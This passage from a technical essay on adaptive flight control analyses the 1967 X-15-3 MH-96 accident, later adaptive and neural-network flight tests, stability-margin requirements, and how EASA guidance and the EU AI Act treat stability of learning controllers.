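The good record also covered only about 13 hours of flying, from 65 free flights averaging about 12 minutes each. By the earlier rule for test runs, 64 flights without a loss are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a loss rate of nearly 5% per flight. Component reliability could not reveal this risk, because the MH-96 could destabilise the aircraft even when every component worked as designed.

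### The flight of 15 November 1967

Major Michael Adams was flying the X-15-3 to about 250,000 feet with several scientific experiments aboard. The times below come from *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* by Barshi, Statler and Orr.

| Time after launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 min 0 s | Arcing in an experiment's motor starts to disturb the electrical system |
| 1 min 33 s | Adams begins a planned wing-rocking manoeuvre, which exceeds the specified bank angles; the nose starts to drift right |
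| 2 min 21 s | Adams reports losing the pitch and roll dampers |
| 2 min 58 s | Adams switches to manual control of the thrusters |
| 3 min 46 s | The electrical disturbance ends |
| 3 min 54 s | Adams reports a spin |
| 4 min 23 s | The spin ends, with the aircraft upside down in a 45° dive |
| 4 min 30 s | The MH-96 enters a limit cycle |
| 4 min 47 s | The aircraft begins to break up |

At first, the gain was too low because the electrical noise repeatedly drove it below the critical value. This would have mattered little in dense air, but the MH-96 also used the average gain to control the automatic thrusters, because a high gain normally meant that the air was thin. To save fuel, it armed them at 90% of the maximum gain and disarmed them at 60%. The noise therefore left the thrusters off for most of the flight above the atmosphere, where Adams needed them, and no cockpit indicator showed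 this. Engineers had met a similar problem during development, when sharp stick movements briefly turned the thrusters off, and had corrected it by filtering the pilot's inputs and allowing for dips in the gain.

When Adams took manual control, he apparently misread his main attitude display. The display had two modes, and Barshi and colleagues conclude that his inputs matched the mode that was not selected. He turned the nose further from the direction of flight until the aircraft was flying sideways, and it entered a spin at about 240,000 feet.

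During the spin, Adams's large commands and the fast rotation masked the signals that normally lowered the gain, so all the gains rose too high, to their maximum. About ten seconds into the spin, a circuit meant to detect a failed gyroscope disconnected the yaw-rate measurement because the aircraft was turning faster than 20° per second.

The aircraft came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet and descended into denser air with its pitch gain still far too high. The stabilisers began to swing back and forth through 20° at their maximum speed of 26° per second, completing a cycle about every 1.5 seconds. Because they were already moving as fast as they could, they could not also respond to Adams's commands or damp the aircraft's motion in pitch or roll. Within 17 seconds, the resulting motion overloaded the structure, and the aircraft broke up at about 60,000 feet, killing Adams.

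### Two explanations of the accident

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, tried to reproduce the accident in a simulation with a nonlinear aircraft model and a reconstructed MH-96. They represented the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right stabiliser, starting 80 seconds into the flight. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15° in heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb and went into a spinning dive. The adaptive gain also showed a limit cycle. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin.

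This shows that a sudden change in the plant could have destabilised a controller of this kind. It is weaker evidence about what happened in 1967. Dydek and colleagues write that no recorded data from the crash were available, and they rely on an account based on radio transcripts. However, Thompson and Welsh had published plots of the aircraft's attitude, stabiliser servo position and pitch gain, and they describe low gains and disarmed thrusters, not a stabiliser that had lost most of its effect. The simulated aircraft has no thrusters, so it cannot reproduce this part of the accident.

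The electrical disturbance mainly lowered the gains, and it ended 44 seconds before the limit cycle began. The limit cycle required high gains, which came from the spin. A single lasting fault in one surface does not explain this change from low to high gains.

Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, used reconstructed flight data and a simulation of the MH-96 to study how electrical, flight-control and instrument failures combined and affected the pilot's decisions. Barshi and colleagues trace the accident back to management, which had not required environmental testing of the experiment that caused the arcing. They also blame the aircraft's design and ground control for failing to alert Adams. Ground staff had seen erratic data and heard reports of malfunctions, but the flight controller kept telling Adams that the flight looked good. They think the aircraft would very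 likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted the mission.

This explanation fits the record better because it accounts for both the low gains and the high ones. Barshi and colleagues still attribute the destruction of the aircraft to loads from the oscillation that the MH-96 induced, and they say its tendency to oscillate near maximum gain was already known. They think Adams would probably have prevented the oscillation if he had disengaged the MH-96 when he took manual control, as he was supposed to.

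Thompson and Welsh reached a similar judgement soon after the accident. Faster actuators, or separate surfaces for pitch and roll, would have prevented this failure, but they wrote that the adaptive feature "cannot be absolved", because in theory it was supposed to work despite such limitations.

### Would a modern adaptive controller have saved the aircraft?

Dydek and colleagues conclude that with a modern controller, all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have ended safely. Their replacement has a fixed-structure controller with gains scheduled for ten flight conditions, an adaptive correction whose parameters have an upper bound, and the correction for input limits described earlier. In the simulation with the damaged stabiliser, the aircraft completed its planned flight using this controller.

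This design avoids a weakness of the MH-96. It adapts to a measured tracking error instead of searching for the edge of stability, so it doesn't need to keep the loop there.

But the simulation does not test the events that destroyed the aircraft. It limits how far a control surface can move but states no limit on how fast, and the fatal oscillation came from a limit on how fast the surfaces could move. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010) likewise describes a replacement controller that accounts for limits on how far the actuator can move. The simulation also replaces the pilot with an automatic controller that follows a planned altitude and speed, which rules out a pilot misreading a display. Near the top of the flight, even a perfect adaptation law could do little with aerodynamic surfaces if the thrusters were off.

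The comparison also does not isolate the benefit of modern adaptation, because the replacement measures more state variables than the MH-96, accounts for coupling between axes and has a separately designed baseline controller. The 2008 paper doesn't report how the baseline controller would have performed alone with the damaged stabiliser. A modern controller might have avoided the final limit cycle, but the evidence doesn't show that it would have saved this flight.

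### Neural networks on an F-15

NASA and Boeing tested neural networks on a modified F-15B in the Intelligent Flight Control System programme, which ran from 1999 to 2009. According to Emami and colleagues, the networks in the first phase estimated how the aircraft responded to its controls, and in the second, from 2003, they could update these estimates during flight. The flight controls did not make full use of the updated estimates, so the second-phase flights tested learning more than adaptive control.

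The second phase, flown from 2006 to 2008, tested the network in closed loop. As in the arrangement described earlier, the network learned during flight and supplemented a conventional controller. Engineers compared flights with and without the network under structural and control-surface faults. The network improved pitch control in the structural cases. With control-surface faults, the results ranged from slightly better pitch response to occasional roll oscillations in which the pilot's corrections reinforced the motion.

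Engineers then changed the network's inputs, added dead zones and made the weights decay during learning (a form of leakage). Results had improved considerably by 2009. The roll oscillations show that a Lyapunov proof for the controller and aircraft may leave out an important part of the loop, because the pilot's reactions also add feedback and delay.

### Learn-to-Fly and L1 control

NASA's Learn-to-Fly programme aimed to replace much of the wind-tunnel and ground testing of a new aircraft with learning in flight. The aircraft starts with a rough model of its own aerodynamics and improves it as it flies. *L1 Adaptive Control with Switched Reference Models* (Snyder, Zhao and Hovakimyan, 2021) describes a version for a small unmanned aircraft.

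The software adds a different pattern of small oscillations to each control surface's commands so that it can separate the surfaces' effects. It then fits a model of the forces and moments on the aircraft. A baseline controller uses the latest model, while an L1 adaptive controller corrects for differences between the model's predictions and the measured motion. The conflict between control and persistent excitation described earlier appeared in simulation, where rejecting disturbances too well also suppressed the added oscillations and made the model harder to learn.

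Each new model also changes the response that the adaptive controller tries to produce, which introduces the switching problem. Snyder and colleagues give each model a quadratic Lyapunov function that decays at a rate of at least λ between updates and may grow by a factor of at most μ at an update. The switched reference system is stable if the time between updates always exceeds

ln μ / λ

by some fixed proportion. With μ = 10 and λ = 1 per second, for example, the software would have to wait slightly more than 2.3 seconds between updates. The analysis then bounds the difference between the adaptive loop and this reference system.

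Snyder and colleagues report that flight tests validated the scheme. A human pilot handled take-off and landing by remote control. After take-off, the pilot flew the aircraft through various conditions, including stalls, and then engaged the autonomous mode, in which the aircraft flew back and forth between two waypoints. The tests therefore support learning during part of a supervised flight, but they do not show that an aircraft could start with an unknown model and take off on its own.

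Other engineers flew L1 control in a test based on Rohrs's counterexamples. They added unmodelled dynamics to the control loop of a small unmanned aircraft, and the loop stayed stable and performed predictably. This is direct evidence that L1 control can avoid the kind of failure Rohrs and colleagues had simulated, but only for the dynamics the engineers added. L1 controllers have also flown on a NASA subscale jet and a piloted Learjet.

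### Stability margins for conventional flight control

The US military specification MIL-F-9490D and its successor, SAE AS94900, set numerical margins for flight-control loops. Over the normal range of flight speeds, the main requirement is a gain margin of 6 dB and a phase margin of 45°. A gain margin of 6 dB means the loop must stay stable if its gain doubles or halves. For structural vibrations, the margins rise to 8 dB and 60°.

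In the running example with b = k = 1, the upper gain margin is 6.8 dB and the phase margin is 53°, so the loop would pass. With k = 1.2, which tolerates the widest symmetric variation in b for the chosen cap on amplification, the loop would fail because raising its gain by a factor of 1.83, or about 5.3 dB, makes it unstable. With k = 1 and a delay of one step, it would fail because it has no margin. The MH-96 could not have met a 6 dB requirement either, because it was designed to keep its gain near the critical value.

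These margins describe a loop with fixed parameters. For an adaptive controller, engineers can freeze the parameters at one moment and calculate the margins, but the margins may change as the controller adapts. In the earlier example of a gain that drifts under a constant push, the loop becomes unstable at a gain of 16.2. After 100 seconds, the gain is 7.7 and the upper margin is 6.5 dB, which would pass. After 500 seconds, the gain is 12.4 and the margin has fallen to 2.3 dB. An approval based on the earlier margin would also need proof that the gain cannot drift this far.

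Civil rules for large aeroplanes set stability requirements for the aircraft's motion. In both the US and European versions, paragraph 25.181 requires short-period pitch oscillations to be heavily damped, whether the pilot's controls are free or held fixed. It also requires positive damping of Dutch roll, a combined rolling and yawing oscillation. These requirements apply to the closed loop of aircraft and controller, whether an engineer or a training algorithm chose the controller's parameters.

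### What European aviation guidance means by stability

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper uses "stability" in two senses. A learning algorithm is stable if small changes in its training data do not greatly change the model it produces. A trained model f is stable if small changes in its input cause only small changes in its output:

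|x − x′| < δ implies |f(x) − f(x′)| < ε

Neither definition includes the plant. The algorithm from the earlier example, which always returns u = −0.1x, meets both definitions because changing the measured state by 0.1 changes the control input by only 0.01. But it does not stabilize the plant in the running example.

A designer who knows enough about the plant can still use a bound on the model's output to prove closed-loop stability. For example, in the earlier calculation for a learned correction, the Lipschitz constant could be as high as 0.77 when b varied by up to 10%. But the designer has to derive the permitted δ and ε from such an analysis.

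The table applies the different requirements to u = −0.1x.

| Requirement | What it limits | Does the unstable example pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Gain and phase margins | The closed loop's tolerance of changes | No |
| Civil damping requirements | Oscillations of the whole aircraft | An aircraft with growing oscillations fails |
| EASA learning-algorithm stability | The effect of training data on the model | Yes |
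| EASA trained-model stability | The effect of input changes on the model's output | Yes |
| Article 15 of the EU AI Act | Errors, faults and harmful effects of continued learning | No numerical stability test |

An aircraft that meets EASA's machine-learning objectives must still meet the ordinary rules for stability and control. It is dangerous to assume that the aircraft is stable because there is evidence that its model is.

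### Rules for learning during operation

EASA's concept paper covers only models that learn before approval and then remain frozen, so it offers no route to approval for a neural controller whose weights change during flight. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety also separates "learned" systems, which stay fixed in operation, from "learning" ones. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, NPA 2025-07.

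Freezing the model avoids several problems from the previous two sections. The weights cannot drift during a flight, and if engineers install updates only between flights, the aircraft never switches controllers in the air. But the plant can still change, so a frozen controller needs enough margin for wear, damage and changes in load.

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, allows high-risk systems to continue learning. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust, and as resilient as possible to errors and faults. If a system continues to learn, its developers must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The Act calls these effects "feedback loops", but they differ from an engineer's control loop, in which a controller's output always influences its next input, whether or not the controller learns. Article 15 does not require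 the motion produced by a control loop to stay bounded.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act applies to aircraft only indirectly. EU aviation law sets most requirements for the products it covers, but the Act requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new aviation rules. The Act originally scheduled most high-risk requirements for August 2026 and those for AI in regulated products for August 2027. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, which would not add a stability requirement.

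Where the Act's high-risk rules apply directly, Article 43 determines when a changed system needs a new conformity assessment. Changes through continued learning do not trigger one if the provider defined them in advance and documented them in the initial assessment. A controller's provider could define a range of gains that share a Lyapunov function, or allow only updates that pass a fixed stability monitor. Either could give the approved changes a basis in control theory, but the Act does not require a proof of stability.
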